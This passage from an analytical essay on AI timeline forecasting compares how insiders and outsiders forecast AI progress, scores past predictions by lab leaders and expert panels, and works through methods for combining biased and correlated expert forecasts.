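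Alexander also argues that people without a company to promote are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. He counts Geoffrey Hinton, who won the Turing Award for work on deep learning, among the unaffiliated experts, but Hinton worked at Google until 2023 and is better described as a former insider. Yann LeCun, who shared that award, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried, so running one doesn't reliably lead people to warn about AI.

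Amodei's early concern about AI is good evidence that he sincerely fears it. It is much weaker evidence that he never uses the fear to his company's advantage, since a person can believe something for years and still choose the most useful moment to mention it. His early concern is also consistent with a selection effect. People who already thought in 2013 that AI would transform the world were more likely than others to start AI companies, and their early conviction doesn't make them right.

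Someone could also be sincere about the risk and still move a forecast from 2032 to 2027 to impress investors or hurry a government. Over half of the respondents to the 2024 survey saw a serious risk of catastrophe, yet their median date for AI solving an open mathematical problem of Millennium Prize difficulty was about 2054, as Todd reports. They shared the leaders' fears but expected much slower progress. To defend the sincerity of Amodei's 2027 forecast, Alexander would need different evidence, such as a dated forecast from before Amodei had a company, or one that he gave colleagues in private and never expected anyone else to read.

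## How past AI forecasts by insiders and outsiders turned out

Anyone can check a forecast once its date has passed, without knowing whether the forecaster was sincere. Researchers have now scored several panels' forecasts of benchmark results, revenue and mathematics, and the dates that company leaders gave for a handful of their claims have also passed. The panels mostly underestimated progress in AI capabilities, while the leaders mostly overestimated it.

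### The 2022 persuasion tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 superforecasters and domain experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants who disagreed about threats such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war tried to persuade each other, and they also forecast nearer events. So far 38 of the 172 questions have resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the superforecasters and the experts had each assigned to what AI later achieved.

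| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (contest mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Gizmodo reports that experts in 2022 expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, but it did so in July 2025. Forecasters competing for money on Metaculus also underestimated progress on benchmarks, according to an Open Philanthropy analysis.

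It is hard to say how much better the experts did than the superforecasters. If the four results were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. But the same improvement in language models led to all four, and if they are counted as a single result, the ratio falls to about three.

Experts were more accurate than superforecasters on the AI benchmark questions, but the two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. People who work on a technology may expect a lot from it whatever its prospects, and in AI that habit happened to make their forecasts more accurate. The benchmark results therefore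 don't establish that the AI experts knew more.

Individual participants also failed to beat a formula that simply extended current trends. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical participant's, but it didn't clearly beat the formula either.

### Forecasts for the end of 2025

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website and newsletter about AI, asked its readers to forecast the year ahead, and 421 answered. Most said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. AI Digest, the research group Epoch AI and the AI Futures Project analyzed the results together.

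| Quantity | When the survey opened | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software issues) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
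| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The median benchmark forecasts were good, especially for a group so convinced that AI was moving fast. If enthusiasm had distorted their answers, the medians should have been too high, but only the SWE-bench median clearly was. However, several weeks after the survey opened, the organizers added new scores from OpenAI's o3 model, which had raised the FrontierMath score to 24% and the SWE-bench score to 71.7%. This made forecasting much easier for those who answered later.

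The forecasters missed most badly on revenue, expecting about half the sales that the companies achieved, even though they were among the most bullish people about AI's near future. The error came partly from the organizers' starting figure, which used an August 2024 number for OpenAI. Epoch AI puts the actual total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion, but a forecaster who started from that figure and expected revenue to triple would still have predicted only $19 billion. The forecasters also expected the public to worry about AI much more than it did.

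### LEAP and the surprise in mathematics

The experts and superforecasters on the LEAP panel underestimated progress on FrontierMath by much more. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025 and was more bullish than most of its members, forecast a score of 32% by the end of 2026. The median expert expected 75% by 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

Todd gives two reasons for his error. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the previous year's faster progress would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. When progress is steady, a rise from 2% to 4% on a hard benchmark is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a score that looks negligible can be two or three years from the top.

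LEAP's forecasts of METR's time horizons followed the same pattern. A time horizon is the length of software task that a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In spring 2026, the panel forecast the longest horizon at 80% reliability by the end of the year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, up from a starting point of 1.5. Before the survey closed, METR measured a horizon of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

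People who track these measurements professionally have also underestimated progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest time horizon any model would reach at 50% reliability by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by early March METR's estimate for a newer model was about 12 hours. More than half of the doublings she had expected in a year had happened in seven weeks. The 12-hour estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR has few tasks that long.

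Forecasters made their largest error in mathematics. The median forecast among researchers in AI Impacts' 2024 survey was that AI would solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty in about 2054. LEAP's median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would solve or help to solve one by 2030, and Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict this. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

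A 20% forecast isn't wrong just because the event happens. The 2054 median is harder to excuse, because it was off by 28 years on a question the respondents' own field was about to settle. Todd thinks his mistake was expecting a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

Although forecasters were too slow about some things, Todd finds that most were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output by now. People also dispute whether benchmark scores measure what matters. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates of METR's horizon with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He estimates that the best models of September 2026 have a horizon of almost 27 hours on METR's scale at 80% reliability. For real work, his ratios imply a horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

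If Naam is right, the panels underestimated AI's performance on tasks that a computer can grade, but may have been reasonable to expect slower progress in its usefulness for office work. However, he reconstructed his figure of 27 hours from a different index of capabilities, and METR did not measure it. He also has almost no data from Anthropic, which may be well ahead of the other two.

### What became of the leaders' claims

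In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, but he didn't say whose code. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, finds that he was probably wrong even on the most charitable reading, that he meant Anthropic's code. Seven months after the forecast, a minority of Anthropic's teams had reached 90%, but across the company AI was writing about half of the code that staff merged into shared projects. Redwood Research based this on public remarks and private conversations with employees. It guessed that reaching 90% would take nine to fifteen months.

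Amodei told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that his prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of the company's code, Amodei said "on many teams" and added that it wasn't uniform. Redwood Research points out that Amodei had an incentive to suggest his forecast had come true, and it trusts Anthropic's precise written claims more than his offhand ones.

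Anthropic's share then rose. A spokesperson put it at between 70% and 90% in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). In June the company said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the new production code it merged (Ghosh, 2026, *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic*). By this measure the forecast was nearly right but several months early, though the June figure doesn't establish that the share had reached 90%.

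If Amodei meant everyone's code, his forecast hasn't come true. Agents opened just over 40% of the pull requests (proposed code changes) on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*. Google is further along, with AI generating 75% of its new code by April, but EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) notes that the share for the whole industry has not been measured.

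The percentage of code written by AI is also a poor guide to how much AI helps. AI makes code so easy to produce that people generate a lot they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to write. Redwood Research guessed that engineers who have AI write 90% of their code would be less than twice as productive as they would be without it.

Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, and he was wrong. He never defined "smarter", so nobody can say exactly how far off he was. Brockman did not announce AGI until more than eight months after Musk's deadline, and even then he used an easier standard than beating every individual at everything. AI did overtake most mathematicians at some kinds of problem in 2026, but people at Google still had to steer or contribute to most code changes that October, which would be unlikely if AI surpassed every engineer.

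Altman made a more careful forecast in January 2025, writing that the first AI agents might join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. Agents arguably did join the workforce that year, at least in programming. By September 2025, Anthropic's coding agent had annualized revenue of more than $500 million, and its use had grown more than tenfold in three months, according to a company announcement that Lifland and Kokotajlo quote.

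The second part is late and incomplete. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 300 million work events at 718 firms and estimated the effects of AI coding tools from differences in when the firms adopted them. Agents made programmers more productive, but only some of the gain reached the firms' software output. Human reviewers became the bottleneck, because reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. Meta planned to go further by reorganizing around AI, which included cutting some teams by 60%, but abandoned the plan, according to an Ars Technica report logged in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

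### Two scorecards that disagree

In October 2026 Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated the pace of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public did worst, and AI experts did somewhat better. Only the AI company leaders were too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd suggests that readers would have done pretty well if they had expected whatever the leaders promised in six months to arrive in six to 18 months.

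Amodei's forecast fits this rule if he meant Anthropic's code, for which Redwood Research expected a wait of nine to fifteen months, but not if he meant everyone's, because the industry was still well short after 18 months. Musk gave himself about a year, which the rule stretches to as much as three, so his claim can't count against the rule until the end of 2027. The rule is easy to satisfy because it allows a threefold delay. Todd also had some reputation at stake. In March 2025 he had argued in an article that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, and critics accused him of believing chief executives' hype. He does list his own misses, and in nearly all of them he expected slower progress than occurred.

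AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives a much worse impression of past forecasts. By September 4, 2026, it had logged 11 predictions and settled five. The one correct prediction was that AI would win a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad. The four misses were the claims by Amodei, Musk and Altman, and Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years.

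Much of the difference comes from the choice of claims. The site collects "the loudest public predictions", which tend to be the boldest. Todd included panels' numerical forecasts, which can be too low as easily as too high. In a list of bold claims with deadlines, overconfidence also becomes apparent before excessive caution does. Musk's claim failed within 13 months, but Yann LeCun's view that human-level AI is about a decade away, which the site also tracks, will stay open for years unless human-level AI arrives sooner.

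The correct forecast was Eliezer Yudkowsky's side of a bet with Paul Christiano. Both men are researchers who study the dangers of AI, not company leaders. Yudkowsky could have taken that side without thinking the gold medal was likely, as long as he thought it more likely than Christiano did.

The grading is also strict. AI Forecast Ledger counts anything that misses its deadline as a failure, while Todd asks how late it was. If Amodei and Altman each got half credit for late or partial results, the score would double from 20% to 40%. Hinton's grade also depends on the measure. He said AI would do better than radiologists, and the site checked whether it had displaced them. The number of radiologists in the United States rose 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, which shows he was wrong to say people should stop training for the job but doesn't settle whether AI could read scans better than radiologists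 could.

A larger set of forecasts shows roughly how much the strictness of scoring matters. The State of AI Report, an annual industry review, has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its score is 48% if only full hits count, 57% with half credit for partial hits, and 67% with full credit. Metaculus recommends choosing the scoring method before collecting any data, because afterwards you can usually find one that supports the result you want. Neither Todd's rule nor half credit for Altman was chosen in advance.

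### *AI 2027* against its own numbers

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. The scenario included dates and numbers, so the group could grade its forecasts more precisely. For each number, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated how fast reality had moved relative to the scenario. Their overall figure for 2025 was about 65%, later revised to about 75%, which means that a year of the scenario's progress took 16 to 18 months in reality.

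The average combines very different results. *AI 2027* predicted that SWE-bench scores would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but they rose only to 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. For September 2026, the scenario predicted that the largest company would have annual revenue of $38 billion, well below Anthropic's actual figure of about $65 billion. AI Digest's readers had also overestimated SWE-bench scores and underestimated revenue.

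Some of the results also depend on the graders' choices. METR's time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace in the group's central model but 0.66 times the pace in the group's published curve, which contained an error. The estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research fell behind the forecast mainly because the authors changed their minds about how large the effect had been at the start. Averaging over categories of prediction gives 58% to 66% of the forecast pace, while individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer the lower range, which is less flattering to the forecast.

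The scenario followed its authors' most likely path, so progress at 75% of its pace doesn't necessarily mean that their medians were too early. But the scenario did err in the same direction as the company leaders, by an amount within Todd's range. Kokotajlo risked his OpenAI shares to stay free to criticize the company, so a stake in share prices is unlikely to explain an error that he shares with Amodei.

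### From short-term scores to AGI dates

Good short-term forecasters don't agree about the long term. In the persuasion tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks. In AI Digest's survey, people who expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030 scored slightly worse than those who expected it later, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

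One reason, according to Epoch AI, is that someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think the scores reveal little about when AI will replace human workers. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, disagree about how much the scores reveal. Erdil has argued that AGI is decades off, and no benchmark result from 2025 would settle which of them is right.

All of the recent scores also come from the same few years of fast progress. Anyone who habitually guesses high would have looked skilled in this period, but would score poorly if progress stalled. Experts haven't always underestimated the pace of progress. In 2016, 352 AI researchers predicted dates for 32 milestones, and about six years later Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged their overall view of progress "just right".

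The leaders' record gives us even less evidence. If Amodei, Musk and Altman each thought his claim 80% likely, and the claims were independent, all three claims would fail less than 1% of the time. At 30% each, all three would fail about a third of the time, and the leaders' record would be unremarkable. Redwood Research reads Amodei's "three to six months" as roughly a 65% chance within six months, but that is a reconstruction. Altman's "might" could easily mean 30%. None of the panels has published separate scores for staff of the frontier companies, so we can't use those employees' answers instead.

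Anthropic officially expects AI at the level of Nobel Prize winners in late 2026 or early 2027. This is the first official company forecast of something like AGI, and it comes due very soon. According to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, no other AI company has an official date. The persuasion tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1% and the experts at 9%. If he does, the result will favor the experts by a factor of nine, compared with a factor of three for the four AI results when counted as one.

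## Ways to combine insider and outsider forecasts

No group of insiders has a long enough record to determine how much its forecasts should count, but a government drawing up a budget has to decide anyway. It can exclude insiders, weight everyone equally, weight people by performance, correct insiders' forecasts for an estimated bias, or report each group separately. Applied to the same three inputs, these methods can give median dates for AGI from 2032 to 2045.

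### Excluding insiders

Excluding insiders works best when outsiders can see most of the evidence and nobody can estimate how far insiders' forecasts are distorted. Caruso (2026), in *Frontier Watch*, argues that people with the largest financial stake in the answer are the worst placed to give it. His company, Q16 PBC, has built an index on that principle. Each panelist separately scores the most advanced AI in five areas, such as reasoning and autonomy. The company combines the scores into a number from 0 to 1, where 1 is superintelligence. It publishes only the median and the spread, once at least ten people have answered.

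Q16 PBC scheduled the first full cycle of its quarterly AI assessment for October 2026. *Volunteer for an independent quarterly assessment of frontier AI capability* asks that panelists not be employed at any lab the company assesses. A former employee with $2 million in shares could still take part under that wording. The post also addresses people interested in AI safety, who may expect superintelligence soon for non-financial reasons. Caruso himself calls the choice of experts the "live problem" and says that independence removes only one bias.

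Q16 also has a commercial interest in the index. The headline number is free, but Q16 charges for the underlying analysis, and Caruso discloses a financial interest in the project. He thinks this rewards accuracy and doesn't favor any particular date. He may be right, but a company selling an alternative to the labs' forecasts also gains when people distrust the labs, and an index climbing toward 1 probably attracts more subscribers than one that isn't moving.

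The main drawback of excluding insiders is that the panel loses their private knowledge. An organizer can recover some of it by letting insiders present evidence for others to judge, as proponents do in earthquake studies. Without insiders, the panel still depends on the companies, because outsiders base their forecasts largely on models that the companies choose to release.

### Weighting, correcting and reporting separately

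Equal weighting requires no judgment about anyone's motives or skill. Gaba, in *Question the Consensus of Experts*, recommends it unless there is a very good reason to favor someone. Equal weighting also avoids errors in estimating each expert's skill and, as *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* notes, in estimating how correlated the experts' forecasts are. But each group's share of the weight then depends on how many of its members are invited. If an organizer invites twenty insiders and five outsiders, the insiders get 80% of the weight, regardless of how much they know.

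With good seed questions, performance weighting gives more influence to an insider who really knows more, without anyone having to take her word for it. It fails mainly when a founder, like Nadia, gets a high weight by answering the seed questions accurately and then gives a distorted AGI date. Sarma and colleagues add that AI researchers have expertise in the field and superforecasters have expertise in forecasting, and that there is no empirical basis for weighting one against the other on AGI.

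Correcting insiders' forecasts for bias would be the best policy if insiders had a long record of similar forecasts that were wrong in the same direction, as railway promoters do. For AGI, even the direction of the bias is uncertain. Masayoshi Son, the head of SoftBank, which invests heavily in AI, said in 2024 that superintelligence was about ten years away. By mid-2026 he was saying about two years, and according to Caruso, he explained that he had deliberately made the first estimate too long. An analyst who added five years to Son's 2024 estimate to correct for hype would have moved it further from what Son believed.

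Reporting the groups separately keeps their disagreement visible. Murphy and colleagues do this for experts, superforecasters and the public, though not for staff of the frontier companies. Sarma and colleagues suggest that decision makers try to understand the different models of technological change behind the forecasts before averaging them. *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014) considers when it makes sense to combine experts' judgments. A government doesn't need a combined forecast to adopt a safety measure that is worthwhile under both the insiders' and the outsiders' dates.

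If insider and outsider forecasts are reported separately and their dates lead to different decisions, readers still have to weight the groups, and they may pick the one they like. Separate reporting also gives each insider more influence over a published number. One person's answer counts for 1/339 of an average of all LEAP's experts, but it would count for 1/20 of a separate average for the 20 who worked at leading companies, so each of them would have about 17 times as much to gain from exaggerating.

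### Treating a forecast as evidence

Morris (1974), in *Decision Analysis Expert Use*, proposed a more general way to use an expert. The decision maker first sets down what she knows about him, and then uses Bayes' rule to revise her own probability when he gives his opinion. She treats his forecast as she would a reading from an instrument whose errors she knows. She doesn't have to decide whether he is lying. She has to estimate how likely he would be to make a remark if AGI were coming by 2030, and how likely if it weren't:

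odds after the remark = odds before × (chance of the remark if AGI comes by 2030 ÷ chance of the remark if it doesn't).

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that AGI is coming very soon, which is odds of 40 to 60, or 0.67. A lab leader then says that it is. She thinks he would be 90% likely to say this if it were true, and still 60% likely if it were false, because he is raising money. Her odds rise to 0.67 × 0.9/0.6 = 1, or a probability of 50%.

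If he said instead that AGI was not coming soon, he would be speaking against his interest. She thinks there is a 2% chance he would say this if AGI were coming by 2030 and a 15% chance if it weren't. Her odds would fall to 0.67 × 0.02/0.15 = 0.09, a probability of about 8%. The second remark moves her much further because the leader would rarely make it without a reason.

These numbers imply an 8% chance that he says something else, such as "it's hard to tell", if AGI is coming, and a 25% chance if it isn't. That answer would lower her probability to about 18%. Averaged over everything he might say, her probability stays at 40%, as it should. Someone who moves toward an earlier date whenever a lab leader speaks has not allowed for how leaders usually talk.

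The results depend heavily on the assumed likelihoods:

| Remark | Chance if AGI comes by 2030 | Chance if it doesn't | New probability (from 40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Very soon" | 90% | 30% | 67% |
| "Very soon" | 90% | 60% | 50% |
| "Very soon" | 90% | 85% | 41% |
| "Not soon" | 2% | 15% | 8% |
| "Not soon" | 5% | 15% | 18% |
| "Not soon" | 10% | 15% | 31% |

The size of the update depends only on the ratio of the two chances. If the leader would say "very soon" almost regardless of the facts, his remark should barely change the listener's estimate, and it isn't evidence for a late date. The "not soon" rows also assume that she has correctly identified his interest. If he were fighting a licensing law and wanted to reassure legislators, he might be 40% likely to say "not soon" if AGI were coming soon and 60% likely if it weren't. Her probability would then fall only to 31%.

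The same approach works when the expert gives a probability. In *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978) describe a meteorologist who says 2/3 on days when it rains only half the time. His forecasts are still useful to anyone who reads his 2/3 as 1/2. In another of their examples, the listener starts at 50%, and the expert's forecasts lean toward the correct answer by the same amount whether or not the event will happen. With their numbers, the listener should multiply the expert's log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), by 1.6. A stated 67% should move her to 75%, because this expert tends to be too cautious.

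A stake in the outcome can reverse that conclusion. Suppose the same expert adds 1 to his log-odds whatever he believes, so that he reports 73% when he believes 50%. His report of 67% then means he believes 43%, and the listener should lower her probability to about 38%. But she can only calculate this if she knows how much he adds, and nobody knows that for AI executives.

### Shared information and shared bias

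If ten leaders say "very soon" and the listener treats each remark as independent, she multiplies her odds by 1.5 ten times and reaches 97%. That would be a serious mistake, because the leaders have seen similar results, read the same papers and raised money from the same investors. Once she has heard one, she should expect the others to agree with him whether or not he is right.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how much information such a group provides. If J equally accurate experts have errors with a correlation of ρ between each pair, they are worth

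n = J / [1 + (J − 1)ρ]

independent experts. With a correlation of 0.6, twenty insiders count as 20/12.4, or about 1.6. Five count as almost 1.5, so the other fifteen add very little, and even an unlimited number could not count as more than 1.7. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, call this answer surprising and explain the intuition behind it.

A correlation of 0.6 isn't extreme. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* cites a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages the magazine would sell each year, with an average correlation of 0.60 between their forecasts. Other studies found 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modeling. However, the formula needs the correlation between forecasters' errors, and some of this agreement may reflect accuracy, since accurate forecasts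 of the same outcomes correlate with each other.

Nobody has measured that correlation for AI insiders, and 0.6 could be too high. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, finds only modest dependence between experts in how close their medians come to the truth, and even less in whether their 90% ranges contain it. He also finds that agreement among experts doesn't predict how well a panel performs. Whether or not 0.6 is too high, a narrow spread of insider forecasts shouldn't reassure a government.

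The most effective remedy is to add people who make different mistakes. If one insider and one outsider are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.2, together they are worth 2/1.2, or 1.67, independent experts, slightly more than the twenty insiders. The same formula can also guide how much weight each group gets. Five outsiders whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 with each other are worth 2.8 independent experts. If the two groups' errors are unrelated, the twenty insiders should get about 37% of the weight, instead of the 80% they would get if every forecaster were weighted equally.

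In practice, the groups' errors are probably related. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasting communities and AI labs share social networks and incentives. They also point out that the companies making the boldest claims often spend the most on data centers. Someone who treats that spending as independent confirmation may be counting the same belief twice.

Shared bias is a separate problem that the formula doesn't cover, because it assumes that errors average out to zero. Suppose three engineers at one company have all seen the same promising test. An analyst can allow for their shared information by counting the test once, and *Combining Overlapping Information* (Clemen, 1987) models this kind of dependence. But if all three also expect AGI five years too early because they hope to see it, their average is five years too early, and adding more forecasters with the same bias doesn't correct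 it.

### Three inputs under five policies

Suppose we want to combine three forecasts. Lena, the research leader from the invented elicitation session, gave a median of 2032. Ruth, a superforecaster with no stake in AI, gave a median of 2045. The chief executive of Lena's company said "two or three years" on a podcast. Even if we generously assume that he meant the same milestone, his remark is difficult to use because he didn't make it for this purpose. *Expert Judgment, Meta-analysis, and Participatory Risk Analysis* calls the task of combining judgments originally made for another purpose the "textbook problem".

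For simplicity, we give each of them a lognormal distribution with a spread of σ = 1, starting in January 2027. The median waits are 5 years for Lena, 18 for Ruth and 2.5 for the chief executive. One possible reading of his "two or three years" is therefore a median of mid-2029 and an 80% chance that AGI arrives between 2028 and 2036.

Equal weighting averages the three distributions. Performance weighting excludes the chief executive, who answered no seed questions, and gives Lena 80% of the weight and Ruth 20% because Lena answered the seed questions better. The bias correction doubles both insiders' predicted waits and then averages all three distributions.

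| Policy | 10% quantile | Median | 90% quantile | Chance by end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude insiders | 2032 | 2045 | 2092 | 7% |
| Weight equally | 2028 | 2033 | 2061 | 39% |
| Weight by performance | 2029 | 2033 | 2055 | 34% |
| Correct for bias | 2029 | 2037 | 2068 | 22% |
| Report separately: Lena | 2028 | 2032 | 2045 | 41% |
| Report separately: Ruth | 2032 | 2045 | 2092 | 7% |

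Under separate reporting, the organizer would quote the chief executive's remark in words, with its date, and leave the quantiles blank.

For a government worried that AGI will arrive early, the important choice is whether to include insiders at all. Every policy that includes them in a combined forecast gives at least a 22% chance of AGI by the end of 2030, three times Ruth's figure. The late end of the range depends almost entirely on Ruth, whose forecast supplies about nine-tenths of the probability after 2061 when the weights are equal.

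Equal weighting also gives the podcast remark too much influence. Without the remark, the median would be 2036 instead of 2033. The chief executive and Lena work at the same company and have probably seen the same results, so counting them separately gives that company two-thirds of the weight.

Equal and performance weighting give the same median here by coincidence. If Ruth had done better on the seed questions and received the 80% weight, the performance-weighted median would be 2041. One or two seed outcomes can change the weights substantially, so much of that eight-year difference could be due to luck.

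How the forecasts are combined also matters. Averaging the three medians instead of the full distributions would give mid-2035. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) advise against combining quantiles this way and find that it increases prediction errors, more with equal weights than with performance weights.

A Bayesian might multiply distributions instead of averaging them. *Combining Expert Judgments* proves that a decision maker should multiply her own distribution by a calibrated expert's and rescale the result so that the probabilities add up to 1. If Ruth did this with Lena's forecast, working on a logarithmic scale, her median would be 2036, the same as if she averaged the two. But she would put 80% of the probability between 2031 and 2050, compared with 2029 to 2071 for the average. Her range would be narrower than the one she started with, even though Lena disagrees with her by 13 years.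 The narrower range makes sense if Lena is well calibrated and has separate evidence, but it is overconfident if Lena has a stake or if both women rely on the same benchmark scores.

### Stretching a six-month delay to ten years

The bias correction doubles waits based on Todd's rule that what lab leaders promise in six months tends to arrive in six to 18 months. The middle of that range is a year, which is twice the promised wait. The corrected median would be 2033 with a factor of 1 and 2040 with a factor of 3, a difference of seven years within the rule's own range.

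Multiplying by a factor may also be the wrong kind of correction. When work promised in six months takes a year, the delay could be proportional, because everything takes twice as long as leaders expect, or it could be a fixed six months for testing and release. The record of six-month claims fits both explanations. For a ten-year forecast, a proportional correction gives 20 years and a fixed one gives ten and a half. In the worked example, the combined median would be 2037 if the insiders' waits were doubled, but 2033 if six months were added to them.

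Short and long forecasts also go wrong for different reasons. A leader who promises something in six months has usually seen an early version of it, and the main risk is that finishing it takes longer than planned. A ten-year AGI forecast could be decades too early if progress stalls, but it could also be too late if AI accelerates research more than the forecaster expected. In that case, a correction that only adds time would make the forecast worse.

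The rule also comes from public claims by company leaders. Lena gave her forecast in private, after arguing against herself, and her median is already more than two years later than her chief executive's. If we double her wait, we assume she exaggerates as much as he does.

An analyst who uses past errors to correct insiders' forecasts should do the same for outsiders, whose panels have mostly expected AI capabilities to improve too slowly. If she doubled the insiders' waits and also halved Ruth's, an equally arbitrary adjustment, the median would be 2035.

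Longer-range forecasts could show which kind of delay is typical. If insiders' three-year forecasts from late 2026 mostly come true by mid-2030, the delay is closer to a fixed six months. If they take until 2032, the total time is closer to double the forecast, and stretching a ten-year forecast to 20 years would be easier to defend.
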